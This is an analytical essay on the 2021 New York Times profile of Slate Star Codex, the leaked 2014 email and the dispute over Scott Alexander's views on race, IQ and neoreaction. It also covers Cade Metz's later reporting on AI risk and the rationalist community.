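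In her essay on the affair, *My New Band Is*, the journalist Elizabeth Spiers disputed the word "interest". She argued that other people discourage girls from computing, and that girls see few role models and face worse consequences for failing, rather than just getting bored with computers. Those consequences are a particular handicap because learning to program means failing repeatedly. Alexander's figure is evidence against the idea that the companies themselves cause most of the imbalance. But it is consistent with both his explanation and hers, because by the age of fifteen a girl could have been put off computing as easily as she could have lost interest in it.

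Metz made his clearest factual error in the same passage. He said that James Damore, whose memo had circulated inside Google that week, attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else". In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Robby Soave replied that Damore had qualified his claims throughout, with phrases such as "may in part explain". By exaggerating the memo, Metz also made Alexander's essay look more extreme. Aaronson was therefore too generous when he said that the article contained no false statements. Metz also noted that a reader on Reddit had seen the memo's resemblance to Alexander's writing, but this was weaker evidence than Alexander's own comment there, which supported the memo's content.

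### Neoreaction and the fringe

Metz acknowledged that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries, but wrote that he "also gave them a platform". His evidence was the blog's list of recommended sites, which included one by Nick Land. Aaronson and Soave replied that Alexander had linked to Land when Land was mainly known for strange writings about AI, before his neoreactionary turn. But Land published *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2012, and Slate Star Codex didn't open until February 2013. Alexander may still have liked Land for the earlier work, and people link to writers they disagree with. Alexander did not mention Land in his statement. On Yarvin, he pointed to his 30,000-word rebuttal and said the two had since exchanged emails about how unfair it was.

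The link is weak evidence for a charge that Metz could have supported much better. Alexander had let neoreactionaries and polite racists argue in his comments since March 2013 and had said so openly. Instead, near the start of the article, Metz quoted David Friedman on the range of commenters, from communists to anarcho-capitalists and from "a literal rocket scientist to a literal plumber". Metz then added, correctly, that they also included white supremacists and neo-fascists, but without indicating how many.

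To explain why it might matter, Metz cited Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist in Lausanne who studies online communities, who told him that a community like this one gives a platform to fringe groups and people with more extreme views. Horta Ribeiro was speaking from general expertise, and his best-known work on radicalisation is about YouTube. Metz cited no measurement of Slate Star Codex itself. The nearest thing to one was Marcus Mann's small network of paths into white nationalism, in which the blog had appeared only once.

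Metz then asked Altman whether conversations on sites like Slate Star Codex could push people towards toxic beliefs. Altman said he had some empathy for the concern, but that people need a forum to debate ideas. His reply defends the forum in principle but doesn't answer the question.

Aaronson decided overnight that the article did have a thesis, which was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed with it in the sense that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. But he objected that Metz had ignored the people rationalism led away from such beliefs. Aaronson said Alexander had dissuaded some of his readers from voting for Trump by taking right-wing arguments seriously. He had discussed this with Metz at length but found no mention of it in the article. Neither Aaronson nor Metz had figures for how many people rationalism had moved in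 either direction.

The most serious revelation in the article has little to do with the blog. In 2013, after TechCrunch's article on the neoreactionaries, Balaji Srinivasan sent Yarvin an email, which Metz had seen. Srinivasan suggested that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter" and send damaging material to the reporter's advertisers and friends. A writer at Boing Boing thought Metz's real story was the serious claim that technology's leaders were close to the far right, and that he had buried it in a "wild and tenuous" story about Slate Star Codex. Srinivasan was already writing to the founder of the neoreactionary movement, so he didn't need Alexander's blog to find neoreactionaries.

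### Revenge, framing or fair comment

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest over his name. Unnamed people "in the know" had warned him that it would print something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He gave no other evidence of a plan to punish him. He compared the article to a famous summary of *The Wizard of Oz*, in which a girl kills the first person she meets and then joins three strangers to kill again. He asked readers not to trouble Metz, who he suspected had written the piece under pressure, and wrote that he was heartbroken about the damage it would do to the causes he cared about.

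Spiers thought that only a very insular community could find the theory plausible, since reporters are too busy with other stories to plot revenge. In seventeen years as a journalist, she had only once seen someone assign an article intending it to be negative, and that was a tiny celebrity gossip item at a tabloid. She admitted that the brevity of Metz's article had led to oversimplification, but thought he had conveyed why people found the blog compelling and had raised a fair question about who has enough power to be an absolutist about free speech. This is a better defence of his motives than of the disputed passages, and she did not discuss the one on Murray.

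Tanner Greer concluded on The Scholar's Stage that the article was misleading but that the Times had not planned it as an attack. He thought framing explained the result better than malice. In his account, reporters have to simplify when they decide whom to interview and what to ask, and again when they fit the answers into a short space. A reporter who expects an internet subculture to resemble Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in video games, will therefore find that it does. Greer added that Times editors settle on a narrative in advance and send reporters out to find material for it. He based this on a former movie editor's memories of the paper from 2004 onwards, which can't show what happened to Metz's article.

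Framing explains why Metz picked Murray, Voldemort and Damore from more than 1,500 posts, but it is a weaker explanation for why he left out the first Murray post's subject, which he could have stated in two or three words.

Other defenders thought that Alexander had invited suspicion. In his *Weekend reading*, Eric Newcomer, who writes about start-ups, recommended a long essay by Will Wilkinson that criticised Alexander for shifting between admitting that he had overreacted in 2020 and defending the overreaction. Newcomer agreed with Wilkinson that Alexander kept noxious people close while claiming to keep his distance from them. Metz's choice of posts also has an innocent explanation. Alexander, a psychiatrist, had deleted his whole blog rather than let his patients connect it with him, so a reporter would naturally look for posts that might offend a patient. But Metz didn't tell his readers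 that he had chosen the posts on that basis, and they would have taken the examples as typical.

Newcomer argued that the blog served as a proxy for Andreessen's and Thiel's views on democracy. They rarely set these out in public, so reporters study what they are thought to read. Newcomer conceded that this could seem "a little specious". The proxy is useful only if the two men tend to agree with what they read, and nobody had shown that they did. When Newcomer asked Metz to respond to his critics, Metz replied that people who had read the story should read it again.

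Soave suspected that the Times was motivated instead by resentment at losing its power to decide what people may say. He had no more evidence for this than Alexander had for revenge. Aaronson first wrote that the article could have been worse. Within two days, according to his *Archive for February, 2021*, he was calling it a "hit piece", and his commenters had talked him out of helping Metz again.

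The article also brought Alexander some readers. Several people commented at Astral Codex Ten that they had first heard of him from the Times, had not come away with a bad impression, and had subscribed. Someone warned them that they were more thoughtful than the average reader, and that many others would vaguely remember hearing that Scott Alexander was a racist. Nobody can tell from the comments which reaction was more common, because people who disliked the sound of him had no reason to visit the blog.

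Yglesias thought the article was terrible and recommended the blog to his own readers, but he was unimpressed by its worries about human extinction. He complained that incredible stakes can depend on whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.001%, and did not find such extreme scenarios "particularly enlightening". His good opinion of Alexander did not affect his objection to the argument.

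### Did the blog move Silicon Valley to the right?

In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021), the economics writer Noah Smith estimated what share of Bay Area technology workers read Slate Star Codex. About 387,000 people worked in technology in the San Francisco Bay Area, and about 8,000 people had answered the blog's 2020 survey. If the blog had four times that many readers, and all of them were Bay Area technology workers, it reached 8.3% of those workers. But only about 40% of those surveyed worked in the computer industry, which lowers the figure to 3.3%, and many of them must have lived elsewhere. Smith was too confident in calling 8.3% a maximum, because the factor of four was a guess. More than half a million people read Alexander's post about deleting the blog, but regular readers were probably still a small minority of the industry.

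A small minority could still matter if it included the people in charge, so Smith also looked at how the industry behaved. In 2014 its political donors were more liberal than those of any other industry except academia and entertainment. In 2020, 92% of the internet industry's donations went to Democrats. Founders of technology companies were more sceptical of unions and regulation than most Democrats, but scored lower than Democratic voters on racial resentment. Companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and had banned Trump from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol. Smith concluded that after eight years of Slate Star Codex, technology had moved away from fascism. He was not partial to Alexander, whom he considered a conservative, and he thought Alexander should have banned the Nazis from his comments.

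These figures are strong evidence against a large effect before 2021, but they can't rule out an effect on a few executives. Donations to Democrats are also weak evidence of what the donors thought about feminism or free speech, the subjects on which Alexander was most likely to have persuaded someone.

Some of the industry's leaders later moved to the right. In July 2024 Musk endorsed Trump, and Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for him. After Trump won, Altman gave a million dollars to his inauguration. The Times article describes Andreessen, Horowitz and Altman as readers or followers of the blog, and Musk as someone who feared AI. Smith's picture is therefore out of date for the leaders, and Metz and Newcomer were right to ask what such people believed.

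Andreessen and Horowitz's turn to Trump is poor evidence that Slate Star Codex influenced them. Alexander had opposed Trump in 2016, and in 2024 he asked his readers to vote for Kamala Harris or one of two minor candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz explained their choice mainly by the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. Andreessen had also become openly hostile to the rationalists' views on AI, and in a 2023 manifesto he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposed. If he had read the blog closely, it had not persuaded him about AI risk, the subject rationalists are best known for. Anyone in his position who was curious about neoreaction could also go directly to Yarvin, as Srinivasan had done and as Thiel did when he invested in Yarvin's company.

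A more modest and more plausible claim is that the essay on tribes gave people in technology a way to describe their irritation with progressive activists, and that this irritation was part of the later turn to Trump. Altman remembered how much people talked about the essay, which is some evidence that it contributed. But he did not say that it had changed anyone's mind, and the executives may have enjoyed it because they were already irritated. To find out, one would need to know what they thought of activists before they read it.

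Another connection came shortly before the 2024 election, when J. D. Vance, then Trump's running mate, mentioned "Gay Rites Are Civil Rites" in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. In that 2019 essay, Alexander argues that Pride parades have become part of an American civil religion. The mention shows that Vance knew the essay and found it useful, as a conservative might if he wanted to describe progressive politics as a kind of faith. By then he had been a Republican senator for almost two years and close to Thiel for longer. When he explained in a 2021 interview why he wanted to replace much of the civil service, he cited Yarvin.

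## The leaked email and the dispute over what Alexander believes

Later in February 2021, Topher Brennan, who had known Alexander slightly online, published screenshots of a private email about neoreaction that Alexander had apparently written in 2014. Brennan thought it was hypocritical of Alexander to accuse Metz of dishonesty. Readers of the Times might have concluded that Alexander had more sympathy for the far right than he admitted in public, and Brennan wrote that "the inference is correct".

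Brennan soon deleted the screenshots, but told Newcomer that they were "100% real". When Newcomer asked Alexander whether he disputed the email, Alexander replied that he didn't want any more articles about himself. Newcomer then asked whether he had said anything about the email elsewhere, and he answered "No." Alexander again declined to comment in 2024, when the philosopher David Thorstad wrote to him about it. Thorstad also asked publicly for credible denials from anyone and found none.

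The one claim that Alexander has denied the email comes from the writer Kiera Havens. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* quotes her as saying that he posted a "categorical denial" on raikoth.net, another of his sites, but doesn't reproduce the denial. If the email were a forgery, Alexander could easily say so. If he wrote it, he could deny it only by lying, and confirming it would restart the argument. His silence is what one would expect if he wrote it, so the email is very probably genuine, though he has never confirmed it.

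### What he told Brennan

Brennan had criticised the rationalists for their dealings with neoreactionaries, and in the email Alexander explained why he didn't think reading neoreactionaries was a waste of time. He linked to a LessWrong thread of 18 to 24 February 2014, so he wrote the email at least four months after "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ".

Alexander's first point was that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." He thought people should investigate some more speculative ideas of the same kind, and that the public's response to the subject was terrible. He asked Brennan never to tell anyone, even in confidence, and said that if Brennan did, he would probably leave the internet or seek "some sort of horrible revenge". Brennan pointed out that Alexander had not asked for confidentiality beforehand. Alexander also admitted downvoting a LessWrong comment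 that he considered correct and important, because he didn't want it on the site.

Most of the email is about who is worth reading. Alexander thought RationalWiki's editors were rarely wrong but almost never informative. He wrote that neoreactionaries produced "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and he thought he could ignore the garbage. The ideas he valued included their views on corporal punishment and some episodes of the Second World War, and the claim that crime had risen tenfold in a century. He also suspected that disputes about race had discredited IQ tests, so employers had turned to college degrees instead, which had led to student debt and poverty. That argument has many gaps, and he left Brennan to "fill in the holes".

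Alexander then gave his reasons for criticising neoreactionaries in public. Posts about them brought in about five times as many visitors as most of his others. He wanted to improve the movement by getting its members to drop monarchy, feudalism and traditional gender roles while keeping their criticisms of social justice. He also wanted to spread the good parts of their thought, and thought the best way to do so was to criticise them publicly while showing some appreciation. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself would be stupid and would make other people less likely to listen.

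Some of this was already public, including Alexander's sympathy for corporal punishment. But he accepted the tenfold rise in crime without repeating the FAQ's objections to such figures. His March 2014 note on the FAQ gave readers some warning that he was having second thoughts about decline, but nothing had warned them of his opinion of HBD or his reasons for criticising the movement.

Alexander doesn't say in the email which groups he has in mind, how large he thinks the differences are, or how much of any difference he attributes to genes. "Partially correct" could mean a strong suspicion about black and white Americans or a refusal to rule out something narrower. His examples of related ideas include *Albion's Seed*, a history of how settlers from different parts of Britain shaped regional American cultures, which isn't about race. He also told Brennan that he was making the strongest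 argument he could, so he may have exaggerated how much he had learned. But he begged for secrecy, and he had no reason to do that for an opinion he didn't hold.

Newcomer concluded that Alexander had a strategy of quietly embracing reactionaries while keeping his distance in public. Jeff Eaton, who comments on the American far right, gave little weight to the word "garbage", because Alexander so plainly thought that intelligent people should listen to the movement. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* argues instead that Alexander's liberalism is sincere, but that he wrongly believed he could sift through such material without absorbing any of it. This fits the evidence better than the idea that he was a secret neoreactionary. He rejected monarchy and feudalism in the private email, as he had in public, even while urging its recipient to take the neoreactionaries seriously.

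The FAQ is now weaker evidence of Alexander's distance from the movement, though. He meant its criticism of the movement's politics, but he also hoped it would help spread some of the movement's other ideas.

### Does the style hide the conclusions?

If Alexander was discreet about race, critics might expect his prose to show it. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, argues in the essay "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing" that his whole style is discreet in this way. Sandifer says that Alexander makes readers feel they are thinking hard about serious matters while he says very little at any given moment. His small, shoddy arguments, in Sandifer's view, add up to a platitude at best and something destructive at worst. Because he spreads them over thousands of words, Sandifer writes, "smoking guns are hard to find, which is of course the point".

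The passage on eugenics that effective altruists argued over in 2020 is a good test because it is short enough to check. Alexander objects that a basic income conditional on sterilisation is too close to coercion, then adds that it would still probably be better than the present system. The objection makes him sound moderate, so readers may be less critical by the time they reach the last remark, which is by far the most extreme and which he doesn't argue for. Sandifer's description fits the passage well, except that the passage is short. But Alexander used the word "eugenics" openly, and anyone who reads to the end can see what he thinks.

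Readers looking for a hidden conclusion can also find one that isn't there. In a 2019 exchange on Reddit about whether the rich control public debate, Alexander said the war of ideas was not yet "a total massacre" but the anti-capitalist side always seemed to be winning. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* paraphrases this as a warning that calls for slightly less capitalism will end in a massacre. Alexander was using "massacre" to mean a one-sided contest, as a sports reporter would.

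Defenders usually reply that careful writing is also long, mild and qualified. A writer who is 60% sure of something ought to sound less certain than one who is 95% sure, and a fair account of the other side takes up space. The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors*, prompted by the Times affair, goes further and argues that oblique writing, done with precision, can clarify a writer's thinking. In Slate Star Codex's *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, Alexander recommends very short paragraphs and numbered sections to help readers follow a long argument. These also make a weak step easier to find.

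Alexander may not be as careful as this defence requires. He has said that he writes a post in a couple of hours and doesn't understand why other people need so long. He is unlikely to conceal his views elaborately at that speed, but he will probably make mistakes. Alexandros Marinos, who thought Alexander had judged the drug ivermectin unfairly, counted 98 errors and misrepresentations in a single long post about it. Alexander disputed much of this but conceded that he had wrongly accused a team of researchers of hiding their main result. Nearly all the errors Marinos complained of favoured the medical establishment, so whatever is wrong with Alexander's method does not lead only to reactionary conclusions.

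Sandifer's argument is also hard to refute, because both the presence and the absence of a damning sentence would count against Alexander. It would be fairer to state Alexander's conclusion in one plain sentence, then ask whether he would accept it and whether he has argued for it. The email does help Sandifer. Alexander was blunt about HBD when he thought only Brennan would read him, so his public vagueness about it was a choice and not just his natural style.

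### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad, a philosopher who also writes academic criticism of arguments about existential risk, made the most systematic case about Alexander and race. He published it on his blog, Reflective Altruism, on 31 October 2024, as the fourth part of a series on human biodiversity (HBD). Gaensbauer (2024) shared it on the EA Forum as *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, at the request of someone who preferred not to post it. The discussion there was better than most on the subject.

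Thorstad quoted the email in full and drew six conclusions from it. He then searched Alexander's other writing for signs of sympathy with hereditarians and eugenicists. He credited Alexander for the FAQ and for some posts in favour of social justice, but argued that a person can oppose the worst racists and still hold troubling views. That is correct, and it is the main weakness of defending Alexander on the grounds that he has often argued against the far right.

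One reader called it unfair and unethical to build a case on a leaked private email whose context nobody knew. Thorstad replied that he had used many other sources, had left out documents he couldn't authenticate, and had warned readers that he couldn't confirm this one. The objection has some merit as a point about courtesy, though by 2024 the email had been circulating for more than three years. Readers can more easily judge whether the case depends on the email, because they can set it aside and see what evidence remains.

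David Mathers, a long-time reader who had gradually come to like the blog less, pointed out that Alexander put "moderate probability" on some HBD views in a review of a book by the conservative writer Richard Hanania. Mathers thought this was not very different from what Alexander had told Brennan. Havens cites a Slate Star Codex post in which Alexander found a theory about the high IQ scores of Ashkenazi Jews "really compelling". The theory is genetic and is an HBD claim by most definitions, although Alexander is Jewish and few people would call it white supremacist.

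A third piece of evidence is weaker than critics suppose. In 2017 Alexander wrote that "hereditarian left" was about as close as he would get to a useful label for himself. The article he was responding to discussed genetic differences between individuals "within ancestrally homogeneous populations" and argued that such differences have no bearing on anyone's worth. Someone could accept the whole article and still think that the differences between races are entirely environmental.

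Alexander's public writing alone shows that he takes some HBD claims seriously. The email shows that he already did so in 2014 and was anxious to keep it quiet. Mathers also used the public record to defend the Times, arguing that Metz had left readers with a true impression of Alexander's views on race, whether or not he had done so fairly. This is about right, but the Murray passage was poor evidence for that impression.

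The most effective criticism of Thorstad concerned his use of context. He reported that Alexander, asked on Tumblr whom he would appoint as president, had named Charles Murray as welfare czar. A commenter, AnonymousTurtle, posted the whole answer. Alexander had been asked to imagine waking up as Donald Trump. He gave the Treasury to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, and made Bernie Sanders vice president so that Republicans would be afraid to impeach him. Mathers thought the names still roughly matched Alexander's real opinions, which is plausible, since Alexander had already written that he and Murray agreed about poverty. But Thorstad's readers could not have known that the answer was largely a joke, and Mathers accepted that Thorstad could have said so.

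Another dispute concerned Project Prevention, an American charity that pays drug users to be sterilised or to use long-term contraception. In 2012 Alexander wrote that he would probably donate to it, though he would feel better about something more reversible. Thorstad treated the charity's interest in working in Haiti as a slide into open eugenics. Nick Laing objected that 61% of its clients were white and that its founder had spent much of her life looking after children nobody else wanted. Mathers agreed that the founder, who had adopted addicts' children, seemed to be trying to stop such children being hurt. He thought Thorstad was upset mainly because Thorstad believed Alexander's own reasons were genetic. Alexander's comment is evidence that he was comfortable with voluntary eugenics before Slate Star Codex existed, but it isn't evidence of his views on race.

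Kaspar Brandner complained that Thorstad never argued that Alexander's claims were false, only that they were outside the range of acceptable opinion. Thorstad could show what Alexander believes without that argument, but he needed it to give readers a reason to think less of Alexander's judgment, because a belief that most people find offensive is a sign of bad reasoning only if the evidence for it is bad. The argument matters most for readers who don't already regard HBD as discredited, since they are the ones who most need persuading.

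Few of them seem to have been persuaded. A LessWrong reader said the article made Alexander look *less* racist, since a determined critic with two decades of Alexander's writing to search had found nothing more convincing. On the EA Forum, the reader who objected to the email told Thorstad that the post undermined his credibility on other subjects. Someone who distrusted Alexander's political judgment but admired his writing on antidepressants replied that people could judge Thorstad's arguments about the far future for themselves, whatever he had said about an unrelated subject. Rationalists who object when critics dismiss AI risk because of Slate Star Codex ought to agree with that reply.

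### Richard Lynn's numbers

In January 2025, Alexander showed that he was willing to discuss race and IQ openly by publishing a post about Richard Lynn on Astral Codex Ten. Lynn was a British psychologist who tried to estimate the average IQ of every country. His estimates ranged from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. Alexander argued that people could accept these numbers without accepting a racist explanation of them.

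In the United States, white people score about 100 on average on IQ tests and black people about 85. If genes explained this whole gap, the average in Africa should be about 81, because black Americans have roughly one-fifth European ancestry, and four-fifths of 81 plus one-fifth of 100 is about 85. Lynn's figure for Malawi is 21 points below that, so something other than genes must account for the difference. Alexander suggested several possible causes, noting that Malawian children sometimes starve, 30% of the population has parasitic worms, and only 40% of students finish the eighth grade. He concluded that better food, health care and schools would probably raise the scores, and that Lynn's data were therefore a reason for optimism.

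This is the opposite of Lynn's conclusion that genes caused the differences between regions. But Alexander said that the finding doesn't rule out a genetic contribution to racial gaps. He said it only suggests that the contribution is below 100%, and that practically nobody had ever claimed 100%. He cited Murray's estimate of 50% but didn't give his own. His argument can't produce one, because it concerns the difference between black Americans and Malawians. Poverty could have lowered Malawi's score to 60 whether the gap between black and white Americans is entirely genetic or not genetic at all.

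He also claimed that anyone who rejects Lynn, and thinks Malawi's true average is in the 80s, should accept a genetic explanation, but this doesn't follow. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Hive Mind"* includes the methodologist Jelte Wicherts's estimate of about 82 for sub-Saharan Africa, compared with Lynn's 70. That is almost exactly what the genetic explanation predicts. But Wicherts reached his figure partly by leaving out samples of students from families with nutrition problems, whom someone who favors an environmental explanation would expect to score lowest. His figure therefore can't show that malnutrition makes no difference.

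The larger question is whether Lynn's numbers are valid. In *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research integrity*, Sear (2023) reports that his figure for Angola comes from 19 people, and the one for Eritrea entirely from children in orphanages. Lynn never explained how he chose his studies, and a review found that the African samples he included had lower scores than the ones he left out. Sear adds that no test is free of cultural assumptions, so people with little schooling will always be at a disadvantage.

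In Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*, Sear counts 174 studies that used the data. By November 2025 she had written to 18 journals and obtained two retractions. Wicherts says in the same article that a newer version by Lynn's colleague David Becker fixes some problems but keeps many of the fundamental ones. Alexander had linked to a defence of Lynn in Aporia, an online magazine. Its reply to the charge of white supremacism is that Lynn ranked East Asians highest, which has no bearing on the sample of 19 Angolans.

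Alexander replied to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*. He did not dispute that Lynn was a racist who had edited a white supremacist journal, but he thought the argument over Lynn's methods was now "of historical interest only" because later research had confirmed the general pattern. He cited World Bank data on what children learn at school and a new set of estimates that put Malawi's average IQ at 66. The new estimates are weak support, since he acknowledged that their authors were affiliated with Lynn. The World Bank data are much better evidence that African pupils do badly on tests, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that a score of 60 in Malawi means the same as it would in Ohio.

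Most people's strongest objection is that Malawians obviously aren't intellectually disabled. Alexander answered that the disabled people we tend to notice have conditions such as Down's syndrome, which impair speech and much else besides intelligence, while someone who simply has an IQ of 60 can seem quite normal. He attributed 50% of the puzzle to this, 40% to the possibility that IQ stops predicting practical ability among people with almost no schooling, and 5% each to Lynn's errors and to crudely biased tests.

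The demographer Lyman Stone pointed out that most Malawians run small farms, which takes planning and arithmetic. An average IQ of 60 also implies that many people score far lower. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, about 16% of Malawians would score under 45 and about 2% under 30, a level at which people generally can't live independently. Alexander said that this gave him more pause than anything else in Stone's comment, and he fell back on the idea that IQ is a poor guide to practical skills at such low levels. That brought him close to his critics' position, because if the number doesn't predict what people can do, Lynn's claim to have measured their intelligence is weak.

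In a separate post, Stone noted that Singapore's figure rises from 97 to 123 in the database, and said that one of two possible explanations for such figures was "absolutely gobsmacking" margins of error. But Alexander's basic distinction is sound. Warne (2022), who is not hostile to such research, also writes that an IQ score does not imply anything innate, and that the national figures cannot by themselves explain why countries differ. Possible causes include schooling and unfamiliarity with the test.

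The Lynn post is a better test of "The Beigeness" than the remark about eugenics. Alexander included a paragraph on how IQ might break down among people with little education, then added in brackets that he didn't want to assert it was true. Days later he gave that idea 40% of the credit. He also admitted he had hoped the link to Aporia would be enough to show what he thought of the quality of Lynn's data. So he had left the most disputed premise of his argument to a link, and a reader who didn't click would have missed it. This is a very strong example for Sandifer's case. But Alexander also printed the best objections at length, conceded several of them and said what he should have made clearer. Someone who wanted his weak points to go unnoticed would not have done that.

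### From belief to influence

Of the three charges against Alexander, this evidence most strongly supports *holding*. He has probably thought since at least 2014 that some HBD claims are likely to be true. He has not said publicly how much of the gap between black and white Americans he attributes to genes. The same evidence counts against the charge that he is a neoreactionary.

The criticism that Alexander hosted neoreactionaries depended less on the leaked email, because he had never denied letting them comment. But in the email he told Brennan that he was happy to have some of them as commenters because they kept telling him interesting things. That makes him look less like a neutral host who tolerated them on principle, which is the usual explanation.

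As evidence of *leading*, the email shows an intention to spread some of the movement's ideas, and the Lynn post looks rather like that plan in action. Alexander took an argument from Emil Kirkegaard, whom Havens links to Lynn's publishing institute, removed the racist conclusion and passed it on to a large audience, thanking him. Whether this changes what readers believe is a separate question. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten used the post to reach a conclusion Alexander hadn't drawn: if Lynn's figures and the prediction for Africa were both accurate, two-thirds of the gap between Africans and white people would be genetic. The calculation works only if the whole American gap is genetic, which Alexander had assumed for the sake of argument.

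In the EA Forum discussion, Matrice Jacobine reproduced an old comment by a white nationalist who had frequented Slate Star Codex and taken part in the Culture War thread. He argued that IQ was a good subject for approaching libertarians and liberals, because they could accept racial differences and still believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. Some would stop there, he wrote, and others would go on to racial nationalism. The intermediate position he describes is close to Alexander's. The comment is good evidence that at least one extremist saw the blog's readers as potential recruits, but he gave no figures to show that the approach worked, and recruiters tend to be optimistic about their methods.

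Another reader, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, was more worried about the effect on the AI debate. The commenter was agnostic about the danger of AI but thought that anyone who took it seriously should avoid being identified with one side of a controversy over race. If fear of AI came to seem right-wing, the commenter argued, people on the left who shared it would first have to disown Scott Alexander, and would then find it harder to argue for their other concerns. Alexander had given a similar reason for wanting the Culture War thread closed in 2019, but by 2025 he was evidently willing to take the risk.

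## How reporters wrote about AI risk after 2021

Alexander's reputation could have made reporters less willing to take AI risk seriously. Cade Metz's reporting is the best test of this, because he has covered both Slate Star Codex and AI risk for the New York Times. He profiled the blog in February 2021. On 1 May 2023 he broke the news that Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In August 2025 he published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about the rationalists' headquarters in Berkeley.

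In the Hinton story, Metz gave a great deal of publicity to the same fear the rationalists had, when it came from an eminent scientist. This counts against the simplest theory, that he dismissed whatever the rationalists feared because he disliked them. He also reported that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, thought the threat was hypothetical.

Two years later, Metz still had doubts. On 15 May 2025 the Times ran an interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and the next day it ran Metz's article "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". A San Francisco laboratory posted the two together under the title *Radically unpredictable times* (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, 2025). Metz relied mainly on a survey of AI researchers, not on who else believes in the danger. More than three-quarters of those surveyed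 thought that present methods were unlikely to produce a machine as capable as a person.

### The "techno-religion"

The headquarters is Lighthaven, a former hotel that Metz called "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, a hostile newsletter post, reprints several passages from his article. In one, he lists criticisms of the rationalists and effective altruists, including claims of sexual harassment in group houses and complaints about an interest in "eugenics and race science". He doesn't present these criticisms as reasons to doubt what the rationalists say about AI.

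He relied more on the comparison with religion. He quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, who asked how much more "cult-y" the group would have to be to count as a cult. Epstein said that cults get people to ignore present problems and attend to "some fantastical future". This criticizes the belief as well as the believers, but it assumes that the future in question is fantastical. Epstein's essay *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* applies the comparison to the whole industry, describing its digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation.

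Zack Davis, the blogger who had questioned Metz about the 2021 profile, questioned him again on 12 August 2025 and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis asked why Metz had written of the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I." rather than just "concerns". Metz answered that people in the community used the same language, or stronger. He had an example in Davis himself, who at seventeen had written in a diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, though more plausible.

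Metz also said that ordinary readers who hear that AI may destroy humanity take it at face value, so they need to know that nobody can say how today's systems would get to that point. "That's a leap of faith, right?" he asked. He had gone further in an audio commentary on the article, saying that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to match the human brain soon, with "no hard evidence that will happen", and calling this "an argument based on faith".

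Davis objected that rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument. Metz could call the argument wrong or quote experts who disagreed with it, Davis said, but an uncertain argument is different from faith. Metz replied, "I didn't say that," although he had used the phrase "leap of faith" a few sentences earlier. He kept returning to the point that "we don't know how to get there."

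Davis then cited evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete, and had found that this time was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models that could manage one-hour tasks would manage eight-hour tasks after three doublings, or 21 months. Metz replied that trend lines sometimes slow down or stop, that METR had also found that AI tools made programmers slower, and that these trends were "logarithmic, they're not exponential".

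The first reply is a fair warning about any forecast, but this trend continued afterwards. By late 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second is compatible with the trend, which measures what models can finish by themselves. In METR's trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on projects they already knew well. The third, which Davis did not challenge, is a mistake, at least about METR's figures, because anything that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially. Metz may have been thinking of METR's graph, which has a logarithmic scale.

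Metz says he is doubtful because nobody knows how to build such a machine, and he cites the disagreement among experts as support. He never suggests in the interview that the rationalists are wrong about AI because of their politics or the way they live. His reason is a good one to doubt people who expect such a machine within a year or two. It is a weaker reason to think the machine will never come or would be safe, and Metz didn't claim either.

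The community's character seems to have affected Metz's choice of words. Davis pointed out that Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50% and clearly hadn't got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. (Hinton has usually given 10 to 20% in public, to allow for colleagues who worry less.) Metz said, correctly, that he had pushed back on Hinton too. But in Hinton's case he reported the objection that the fear was "hypothetical", whereas he himself called the rationalists' fear "near-religious". A reader who saw only the second description would find AI risk easier to dismiss.

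Metz has a partial defence, because the rationalists, unlike Hinton, hold an annual winter ceremony, the Secular Solstice, and many of them live together. A commenter on the interview thought that "near-religious" was less insulting to the Times's readers, many of whom are religious, than to rationalists. Those readers might take it to mean a concern about the end of the world that makes moral demands and holds a community together, which is accurate enough. This defends the adjective in the article but not the audio commentary, where Metz contrasted faith with hard evidence.

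Davis complained that there were smart people on both sides and that Metz was calling only one side faithful. Metz answered that he was "pointing out a key part of the debate". He was writing a book about how this community had influenced the leading AI companies. That history is a legitimate subject, but his readers learned much more about where the belief came from than about whether it was true.

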